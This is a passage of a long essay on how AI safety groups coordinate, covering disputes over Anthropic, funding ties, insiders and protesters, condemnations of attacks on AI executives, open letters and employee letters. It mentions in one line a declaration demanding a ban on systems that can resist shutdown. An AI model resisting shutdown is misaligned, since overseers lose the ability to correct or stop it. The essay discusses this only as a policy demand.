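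Whether supporting the most careful company reduces risk depends on how much the support also speeds up the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company gets to superintelligence first and 30% if anyone else does, and that support from the safety community raises the careful company's chance of being first from 25% to 50%. The overall risk falls from 27.5% to 25%. But another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra speed adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 28%, which is higher than it would have been without the support.

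Suppose a pessimist puts the two risks at 90% and 95%. The same support then lowers the total by only 1.25 points, even if it speeds nobody up. A treaty campaign with a 5% chance of success would lower it by about 3.7 points in expectation, if a treaty would bring the risk down to 20%. So two people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions about a job offer from Anthropic.

The calculation leaves out how a careful company's example affects other people's opinions. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported a debate about this between Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk, and the YouTuber Rob Miles. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but thought that by building AI anyway they made it acceptable for anybody to build it. Miles thought the company was well placed to work on safety, though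 he too would have preferred that nobody was moving towards superintelligence. Other critics fear that a company with a good reputation for safety creates a false sense of security, making strong regulation less likely.

In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its mission. They included enormous purchases of computing power, a revised responsible scaling policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down alone, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. In a long reply, Amodei called the first four items ordinary business and agreed the company could have handled three others better. He listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as holding back a powerful model for months and blocking so many biology questions that competitors advertised their laxer filters. He also gave the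 central argument for the strategy, that a company has far more influence over its rivals when it is at the frontier.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi thought that the sacrifices were real, and that people's verdicts on the company depend on how hard they think the problem is. If care and competence are enough to solve it, Anthropic could plausibly fix its failings. If the problem is much harder than that, being the best of the companies doesn't help much. Lists of good and bad deeds can't settle this, because both sides could accept every item and still disagree. Eight days after its newsletter described the debate, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement against Anthropic's safety branding, just before the company's share sale.

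### One resignation, several responses

The reactions to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 show how these views lead people to respond differently to the same accusation. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself.

Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Parmy Olson quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Olson also quotes a June post in which Anthropic explained why it was carrying on. The company said that slowing down would be good, but could make everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

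The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic and had already left the company, called for more transparency and for safeguards that don't depend on the companies. This request is compatible with either plan, because people who expect the race to continue want outsiders to check the models, and those who want to stop it need evidence to show governments.

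Amodei responded by calling for pacing. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he offered to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so they could watch Anthropic's safety practices from within, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also set out possible agreements with China and other rivals, ranging from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he thought would be much harder to get.

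David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express, for *The AI safety debate*, that regulation was not enough and that the world needed an immediate, indefinite moratorium on frontier AI development. Amodei, by contrast, had said that pacing does not mean stopping.

A convener who wanted a joint statement that week would have struggled to word it. For people working on Plan 2, evaluators with badges were a real gain, and the sensible response was to welcome the offer, hold Anthropic to it and press the other companies to match it. For people working on Plan 1, the offer was risky because politicians might conclude that the industry was dealing with the problem. Krueger would not have signed a statement that praised Amodei, and many of the people still employed at the companies would probably not have signed one that demanded a moratorium.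 Benton's request was the likeliest common ground, although it leaves out what each side cares about most.

### Who pays for the work

Money makes these disagreements harder to settle. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

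Coefficient Giving and Anthropic also have personal ties. Texas Public Radio noted that Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. In late 2025 Carlsmith moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He showed his farewell post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

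None of this proves that anyone has bought a favourable opinion. Karnofsky and Carlsmith may work at Anthropic because they already believed in its approach, and people who believe in an approach also tend to fund it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether someone supports the company out of conviction or self-interest. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes his remark from a survey of 17 prominent people in the field about its mistakes. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The ties will probably grow as a result, because employees who donate their shares could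 become some of the largest funders of groups whose job is to criticise their employer.

A large funder is also the closest thing the community has to a coordinator. It reads proposals from rival groups before work starts, so it can spot when two of them plan the same work, and it can pay one organisation to study a policy and another to campaign for it. It can also make cooperation a condition of a grant, the kind of selective incentive Olson thought large groups needed.

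The drawback is that everyone adapts to the funder's view. Groups don't write proposals they expect the funder to dislike, so the funder sees little demand for such work. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claimed in 2025 that Plan 2 received so much more money that even many people who preferred it would think extra money did more good going to Plan 1. The post gave no figures, and its author couldn't tell whether the main funder opposed Plan 1 or was merely uneasy about an idea so far outside ordinary politics.

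Relying on a few donors also means that funding can disappear suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for much of the community's first serious push into American politics until the exchange collapsed in late 2022. One commenter under Tegmark's post, who was involved at the time, blamed the collapse for most of the lack of practical political work over the next two years. Political money now comes from more places. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described committees that back AI safety as a major funding force in that year's elections, while the industry's best-known committee reported no new donations for the quarter.

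In an online discussion of which policies to promote, someone from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that everybody was pushing their own idea and suggested uniting around red lines, or agreed limits on unacceptable risks. An American advocate who had worked on coordination among groups in the United States replied that it had been somewhat helpful, but that different organisations had different funders, principles and interests. The groups told each other what they were doing, but they did not drop their own projects to adopt a common one.

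One would expect this if the groups' plans differ for reasons other than ignorance of each other's work. An organisation may learn that three others are working on reporting rules and still have a grant to work on them, staff who know the subject and members who would object to anything stronger.

### Insiders and protesters

Perhaps the groups don't need a common plan. Under a deliberate division of labour, some people would take jobs and use private influence in companies and governments (inside strategies), while others would apply public pressure (outside strategies).

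At first, the community worked almost entirely on the inside. Transformer credits that approach with some successes, including President Biden's 2023 executive order, safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act and more computing power for safety research at the companies. Governments can undo such gains quickly. Trump revoked the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. Inside work can also make a company look more respectable without changing much of what it does.

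Protests started very small and have grown. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week in 2025, after deciding that a short protest could not put pressure on a company. A march past AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Its demands included a commitment from each chief executive to pause if all the others do. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said turnouts are low because people who really understand AI risk tend not to like protesting.

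Some insiders have turned to public advocacy. MIRI treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but its president, Nate Soares, spoke at the March protest, a month after he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes as a model the campaign against the slave trade, in which parliamentarians lobbied lawmakers while a popular movement grew outside. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, 20 years after abolitionists founded their committee, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades. That is much longer than people who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have.

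A division of labour also requires insiders to avoid telling officials that the protesters are cranks, and protesters to leave insiders with enough of a reputation to be useful. Elmore rejects this arrangement. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed her about her public quarrels with Yudkowsky, Zvi, Coefficient Giving and others. She called Carlsmith a sellout and said that nobody serious about safety gets to work at Anthropic. Sparing the feelings of safety staff would be a mistake if she is right that they mostly help the company look responsible, but if she is wrong, she is discouraging some of the few people who could tell the public what happens inside. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, asked whether Elmore's approach alienated people for little benefit.

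A long-time campaigner on inequality and climate change proposed a less demanding approach called "supportive non-coordination". Conservatives worried about AI would campaign honestly as conservatives, leftists would do so as leftists, and they would wish one another well. This suits groups with different principles because nobody has to sign anything, but it can't prevent two groups from asking the same official for incompatible things.

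Richard Ngo (2024) made a different criticism in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, arguing that the community tends to increase its own power by raising money, placing people in governments and companies, and favouring its own members for jobs and grants. He didn't accuse its members of bad motives, but outsiders can't see motives, and they resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. He advised doing more work that outsiders would accept as legitimate, such as informing the public, and doing more to help competent decision-makers, whether or not they already worry about AI. He also warned people against seeing it as their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because that belief tempts them to control others, which provokes resistance and then seems to call for more control.

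A later commenter argued that the post underrated political polarisation, because in the United States any issue prominent enough to produce laws will also divide the parties, however considerate its advocates are. That may be so, but Ngo's advice is still relevant to coordination. A single plan for every group, paid for by one funder and carried out by former colleagues, would look to outsiders like a grab for power. It would also be the kind of bet on uncertain beliefs that Leicht warned against.

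### What radicals do to the moderates beside them

Whether protesters help insiders is partly an empirical question. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. Radicals may increase that support by making the moderates look reasonable, or reduce it by discrediting the whole movement.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied. They supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical aims alone did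 not have this effect. Contrast seems to explain the result, since the moderate group appeared less radical beside the extreme one and participants identified with it more.

The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a description that clearly separated the two groups. News coverage rarely separates them so clearly, and passing a new law takes much more than improving people's opinion of a group.

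Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that week could explain part of this small change. Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular, with drawing so much attention to home insulation that moderate groups could win policy changes, although Insulate Britain itself declared that its action had failed.

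Social Change Lab applied this experience to a new movement in its 2025 report on AI. It argued that advocacy had relied too much on experts and been too remote from the public, and that social movements might suit a technology that changes so fast and unpredictably. Co-author Cathy Rogers told Transformer that radicals can raise the profile of an issue to everyone's benefit, but that violence can make a whole movement seem tarnished.

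Contrast with radicals may help moderates less in AI than in climate change, because it can't help groups that the public doesn't recognise as separate. Most people have known for years that Friends of the Earth is different from activists who block roads, but hardly anyone could tell PauseAI from Stop AI, or either of them from a research institute. Leicht has raised a related worry that a popular movement could lead people to associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

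### Disavowing violence

This gives groups a practical as well as a moral reason to respond quickly when somebody linked to the cause turns to violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat it believed came from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned any form of violence.

A worse case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence,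 intimidation and harassment". Many others in AI safety condemned it just as quickly.

Disavowals are easier to coordinate than almost anything else these groups do. Each group has its own reasons to condemn an attack immediately, whether or not the others do, so nobody needs to negotiate a text or wait for enough others to join. Groups that agree on little else can publish nearly the same statement within hours.

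Between attacks, it is harder to stay clear of violent language, because doing so may mean giving up an ally. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later because clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. In parting with him, the centre lost someone with a gift for reaching people outside the field.

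The community's condemnation does not control how other people react. Transformer found Instagram and Reddit users joking approvingly about the petrol bomb, and within 48 hours police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house, reportedly with no connection to the first suspect. Some organisers conclude that the community should offer angry people something lawful to do. They point out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to regular attacks on oil executives, and that a protest group can give frightened people company and a task. PauseAI's public chat evidently did not do that for the first suspect, although PauseAI can hardly vet everyone who posts in an open forum with thousands of readers.

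## Public statements and how their wording decides who signs

Disavowals are quick because each group writes its own, but a joint public statement takes longer because any phrase in it can deter people from signing. Organisers write joint statements mainly to create common knowledge of how many experts are worried. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists this as one of the statement's aims.

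### From a claim to a list of names

Organisers first decide what they want people to learn. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted to show that far more people in AI privately feared it than anyone realised. He thought a long list of policies would dilute this message, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories had no part in the drafting and first heard of the letter when someone asked them to sign. An organiser can instead ask the people whose names matter most what they would sign, then write a text to fit. This is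 slower and may produce a weaker claim than the organiser hoped for, but the organiser finds out early if the best-known people all object to the same word.

Organisers then circulate the draft in private. Hendrycks's centre showed its sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it spread from them to the big AI companies, where some employees signed. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the pause letter's signatories by two MIT students, reports that the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publishing the letter. The institute seems to have taken at least as long in 2025. It dates the text of that year's superintelligence statement 22 September, a month before the launch, and one person who was quietly passing it around thought the organisers had secured some of the major names first.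 By this stage the wording is nearly fixed, because any change means asking everyone who has signed whether they still agree.

The pause letter's signatures were poorly checked. Somebody posted the letter on social media before the press embargo ended, and people maliciously added false names before the Future of Life Institute was ready. Some of those listed said they had never signed. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, which is practical for a few hundred people. For its much longer lists, the Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entries. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. People could also sign the 2025 statement through Eko, a campaigning site, and plex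 (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, thought those signatures were added to the total with lighter checks.

On release day, organisers try to give reporters more than the statement's text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and notes that nobody in Meta's leadership had signed. The 2025 launch came with an opinion poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, reports that 64% of Americans didn't want superintelligence developed before scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, although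 the 95% presumably included people with no opinion.

Public statements draw follow-up questions. By 31 March 2023 the institute had published answers to the most common objections to the pause letter, and on 12 April it published a paper of policy recommendations. Others helped explain the letter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), told the BBC why he had signed, and CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists several more interviews with its researchers.

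### Three statements and what they asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the most specific of the community's three best-known statements. It specified how long companies should pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

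| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | All AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments make them | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
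| Signatories | Over 1,000 at first, later 31,810 | Over 350 at release | Over 15,000 on the first day, 134,015 by 2026 |
| Who they were | Professors, technologists and business leaders, with few from the leading AI companies | AI scientists, other academics, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Scientists, clergy, actors, politicians of left and right, and the public, but no head of an American frontier AI company |
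| What followed | Intense coverage, but no pause | Wide coverage; the text required no particular action | Wide coverage, but no prohibition |

Signature counts are rough. Struckman and Kupiec reported that the pause letter had more than 50,000 signatures after two months, well above the number the institute later displayed, perhaps because the institute removed names that failed its checks.

In general, the more a statement demands, the fewer and less varied the people who will sign it. Who dropped out is a better test of this than the total number of signatures, because the Center for AI Safety sought experts and public figures for the extinction statement, while the Future of Life Institute invited everybody to sign the superintelligence statement. The latter collected hundreds of times as many names despite demanding far more. Demands mostly drive away the people they would restrict,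 and a prohibition on superintelligence would keep AI companies from their main goal but wouldn't restrict a bishop or an actor. The 2025 superintelligence statement therefore had narrower support than the extinction statement inside the industry and broader support almost everywhere else. It lost the companies' leaders but gained Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

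A softer demand can get industry leaders to sign again. In "Pacing the Frontier", their July 2026 request, AI company employees asked only for help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist both signed it.

Longer statements also lose signatures, even when the demand stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a letter makes ten claims, 90% of the people asked accept each one, and their objections are unrelated. If people sign only when they accept every claim, about 35% will sign. Hendrycks kept the extinction statement to one sentence with this in mind. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quotes him as saying that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

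A statement with few demands doesn't commit its signatories to much. Meyer suspected that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic liked the sentence because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. A policymaker later complained that it left out international cooperation and so could be read as experts asking for more research money. It also left many disagreements among the signatories unsettled. The centre that had collected Dario Amodei's signature later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, the November 2026 text against Anthropic's safety branding.

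### Who signed one and refused another

Bengio and Russell signed all three. Many other people signed one or two, and their reasons show which parts of a text matter.

Altman refused to sign the March 2023 pause letter, saying that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which had even less nuance but didn't call for a pause, so he probably objected more to the pause itself than to the missing detail. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter because he still worked at Google and was holding back from criticising any company. After leaving, he signed both the extinction statement and the later superintelligence statement. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Wozniak later signed the superintelligence statement.

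Some people objected to the danger the statements focused on. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work the pause letter cites in a footnote, wanted attention on the harm that companies were already doing in the name of AI. A shorter or milder text would not have won over someone with this objection. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement even though AI could draw attention away from the climate. He hoped that this time the world would act on a warning while there was still time.

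Zvi refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed, but he signed the other two. He also reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares of MIRI would have worded the superintelligence statement differently but signed it because he didn't want to quarrel with allies over small differences.

Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he had offered the superintelligence statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies, and none had signed. Someone at OpenAI replied that the statement was too vague to turn into good law, that superintelligence had no agreed definition, and that a prohibition would push companies and countries to develop AI secretly. This person encouraged any colleague who disagreed to sign, and expected no retaliation. But an employee of a leading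 AI company, possibly also OpenAI, had told Tegmark that he would have signed if he weren't afraid for his career, so a missing name could reflect either disagreement or fear.

The two conditions for lifting the prohibition were probably meant to moderate the statement, but each put somebody off. One commenter, who had signed the extinction statement, liked the condition about scientific consensus and would have signed if the text had ended there, but objected to requiring public support because the public had once opposed smallpox vaccines and seat belts. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a flat call never to build superintelligence, but a rule against building it *until* it was proven safe seemed to him to leave no way for research to continue. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the clause was there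 to please people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

Readers disagreed about what the statement asked for. Russell, who had signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, treated it as a call to stop AI altogether. Another commenter under Tegmark's post thought a voluntary moratorium like the one on recombinant DNA would satisfy it. This vagueness helped people with different policies in mind to sign together, but it also let opponents attack whichever version they found least attractive. Ball, for example, attacked a version that required a world organisation with essentially unchecked power.

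Tegmark defended the statement's vagueness by pointing out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. I think Tegmark's analogy only partly defends a text that people are asked to sign, because it justifies asking for a law before drafting it but doesn't show that anyone can draft this one.

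### What the pause letter's signatories believed

Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. In spring 2023 they emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, along with nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. Of the 143 people they wrote to, 37 contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest through an online form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. All of them approved how the paper presented their views.

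Almost none had signed the letter with much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

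Some signatories hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful, since no company wanted to slow down while its rivals carried on. Others wanted regulators or the public to take notice. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The signatories' worries ranged from disinformation and fraud to job losses and the concentration of power. A few feared extinction, including the software engineer James Koppel, who thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

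Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is small and biased. About three quarters of the people they contacted didn't reply, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. So we can't use the interviews to estimate what share of the tens of thousands of signatories feared extinction. But they do show that prominent early signatories could reject most of a letter and still choose to sign it.

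Many people seem to weigh a letter as a whole when deciding whether to sign it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". A long and alarming letter can therefore attract many signatures, whereas a 600-word letter would attract few if people refused to sign any text containing a claim they rejected. But the more tolerant the signatories are, the less readers can infer about their opinion of any particular sentence. The institute admitted that not all signatories fully agreed with its letter.

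A reader can safely infer that most signatories thought publishing the text would do more good than harm. In this case they also believed that AI was moving too fast and needed some regulation. The extinction statement is a single sentence, which leaves much less to disagree with, so a signature on it is better evidence that the person takes extinction seriously. It is not evidence that they think extinction is likely or favour any particular remedy. No list of signatories can show how common a view is among experts, because organisers rarely publish how many people they asked and how many said no. Hendrycks wanted the extinction statement to disprove the idea that only a handful of people in AI were afraid, and its 350 names did so, but they could not establish what most AI researchers thought.

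### Alignment researchers who agreed with a ban but wouldn't sign

In 2025 the LessWrong writers Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński tried to get people who had done technical AI safety research, mostly outside the frontier companies, to sign a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence. They had already argued, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, that many people who join AI companies to make them safer would prefer a ban to the present race. Now they wanted to show the public and politicians how many researchers supported a ban, which they believed would astonish most people. They circulated the statement privately, and some researchers who agreed with it declined to sign.

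Many of the objections were about wording. Researchers found a term ambiguous, preferred their own phrasing, or wanted the statement to mention the issue they cared about most. The organisers replied that nearly everyone has a favourite wording that few others share, and that each addition to please one person would lose another. Signatories could publish their reservations separately. Some people agreed with the core of the statement but said the text misstated their views. The organisers conceded that this was a good reason not to sign, but asked them to consider whether the difference was worth the lost publicity, since an individual might have to write a bestseller to make the same point as widely.

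Other researchers were uneasy about the ban itself:

- Some would not support a permanent ban. The organisers answered that the text did not mention permanence and that no law is impossible to repeal. They had in mind something about as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- Some wanted the text to explain how the ban would end. The organisers expected it to end like any other, once scientists and the public had changed their minds, though they admitted that this could happen too late, as they thought it had with nuclear power.
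- Some thought that governments would find superintelligence too valuable to give up. The organisers pointed to cloning and other tempting technologies that countries had restricted.
- Some felt able to judge technical facts but not policy. The organisers said that politicians need clear signals from experts before they take difficult decisions, so silence has an effect too.

The remaining objections were about the researchers' own circumstances. Researchers who already spoke out in public saw no need to sign. The organisers asked them whether they would want their names removed if someone else compiled a list from their public remarks. The organisers told those who had never spoken out that one sentence took little effort and was better than silence. Researchers who doubted that they were experts could be listed under their actual jobs. Those who didn't want the exposure could make a conditional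 pledge like the one Tegmark offered to company employees.

A last group wanted to save the community's influence until a catastrophe made politicians listen. The organisers thought a crisis would be useful only if the groundwork was already done, and that opponents would use the silence to describe support for a ban as fringe.

One critic thought most of this trouble arose because organisers wrote a statement for the general public before consulting researchers. Good researchers care about saying exactly what they believe, the critic argued, so organisers who do this should expect refusals. The critic recommended first asking researchers which statements they could accept, and guessed that the extinction statement came about this way. Another reader replied that organisers could also try to persuade people to support in public what they already support in private.

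The critic's explanation fits the objections about wording better than it fits the other objections, because redrafting would not persuade someone who feared for their reputation or thought the timing was wrong. The organisers' answers also depend on researchers being as relaxed about imperfect wording as Vardi was, and someone who studies how an ambiguous instruction could lead an AI to do the wrong thing may be less relaxed about it.

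### What a statement can change

Press coverage is the easiest effect to trace. All three statements received a lot of it, and the pause letter set off weeks of public argument about whether a pause was possible or wise. Perilli, a former technology executive whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought nothing else could have attracted so much attention from the media and regulators.

Effects on governments are harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education and science, had used the pause letter to urge its members to move faster on AI ethics, which is a direct but modest link. The institute also said that, in the same week as the letter, a research centre had asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, but a complaint filed so soon was probably already being prepared before the letter appeared.

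In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden, and Sam Altman testified in the Senate. Both events came after the pause letter, which may have made them more urgent. The extinction statement came out later that month, so it can't have caused them. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so it's impossible to know how much difference the letter made.

Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), published when the superintelligence statement came out. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who had signed, believed the companies had slowed down a little, but said it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have rushed even more.

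A short statement can stay useful long after the media coverage ends. Two years after the extinction statement, Buteau still found it the most effective single sentence for convincing people that experts were worried. The superintelligence statement has led to some of the detailed work that Ball found missing. At least one research report cites it and describes what a prohibition could look like in practice. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also turned general worry into more specific demands, such as a rule against designing systems that can resist shutdown.

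Statements can also do harm. In mid-2023, some people in the community feared that if AI posed no extreme danger for another decade or more, the public would remember the warnings as a false alarm and ignore later ones. Zvi did not sign the pause letter, but he came to regret having welcomed it. He argues that it weakened the extinction statement and that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone concerned about advanced AI, as if everyone concerned had wanted a pause in 2023. Krishnan's reading of the superintelligence statement is some evidence for this, since he mistook a narrower demand for a call to stop AI. But opponents might have found something else to use without the pause letter, so its harm is about as hard to measure as its benefits.

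## Joint action by employees of AI companies

An AI company can ignore a letter from outsiders more easily than one from its own staff, who can quit and who know things about its models that outsiders don't. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (December 2026) that staff objections and outside criticism have achieved a lot with modest effort. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and managers fear that good staff will be hard to hire or keep if they come to see the company as a villain.

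Employees also have more to lose. Part of their pay is usually equity, so a protest that damages the company costs them money. Most have promised to keep the company's secrets, and a researcher known for leaking would struggle to find work at any of its few rivals. Many like their colleagues and believe in the company's mission. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and he gave up equity to stay free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

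### OpenAI's staff against its board

Employees won their clearest victory in November 2023, against the board responsible for overseeing OpenAI. On Friday 17 November, the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, reportedly because the directors thought he had misled them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day, and three senior researchers resigned that night, according to a timeline by Neuron Makers. Investors pressed the board over the weekend to reinstate Altman, but talks stalled over who would control the board. On Monday morning, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there.

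OpenAI employees circulated a letter the same day demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories threatened to leave for the new Microsoft team. The number of signatories passed 500, then 650, then 700, out of about 770 employees. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman. Brockman later recalled that the rush to sign had briefly crashed Google Docs, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Altman was back in charge within the week.

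Employees signed so quickly partly because Microsoft had removed most of the risk. Signatories who had to carry out their threat to quit could expect a job there with the same boss and many of the same colleagues. Staff were also gathering in one another's homes and backyards to make speeches about what to do next, so everyone could see how many others were ready. After the first few hundred people had signed, the greater risk was staying at an almost empty company. By the end, people who hadn't signed stood out, so the last signatures are poor evidence of what those signatories thought of Altman or the board.

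Transformer reported that four people known for their concern about AI safety had apparently not signed the letter: Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by May 2024, and the company reportedly fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. A threatened walkout advances whatever goal nearly all the staff share, which in 2023 was getting their chief executive back. The employees most worried about AI were too few to make a comparable threat.

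### A right to warn

In June 2024 a much smaller group asked for permission to speak. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter about the right to warn people of AI's dangers. The Hill quoted their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked the companies to accept four principles, which the website AI for Less Suffering summarises:

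- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- a way to report concerns internally that is verifiably anonymous;
- a culture in which staff may criticise the company to regulators and the public;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

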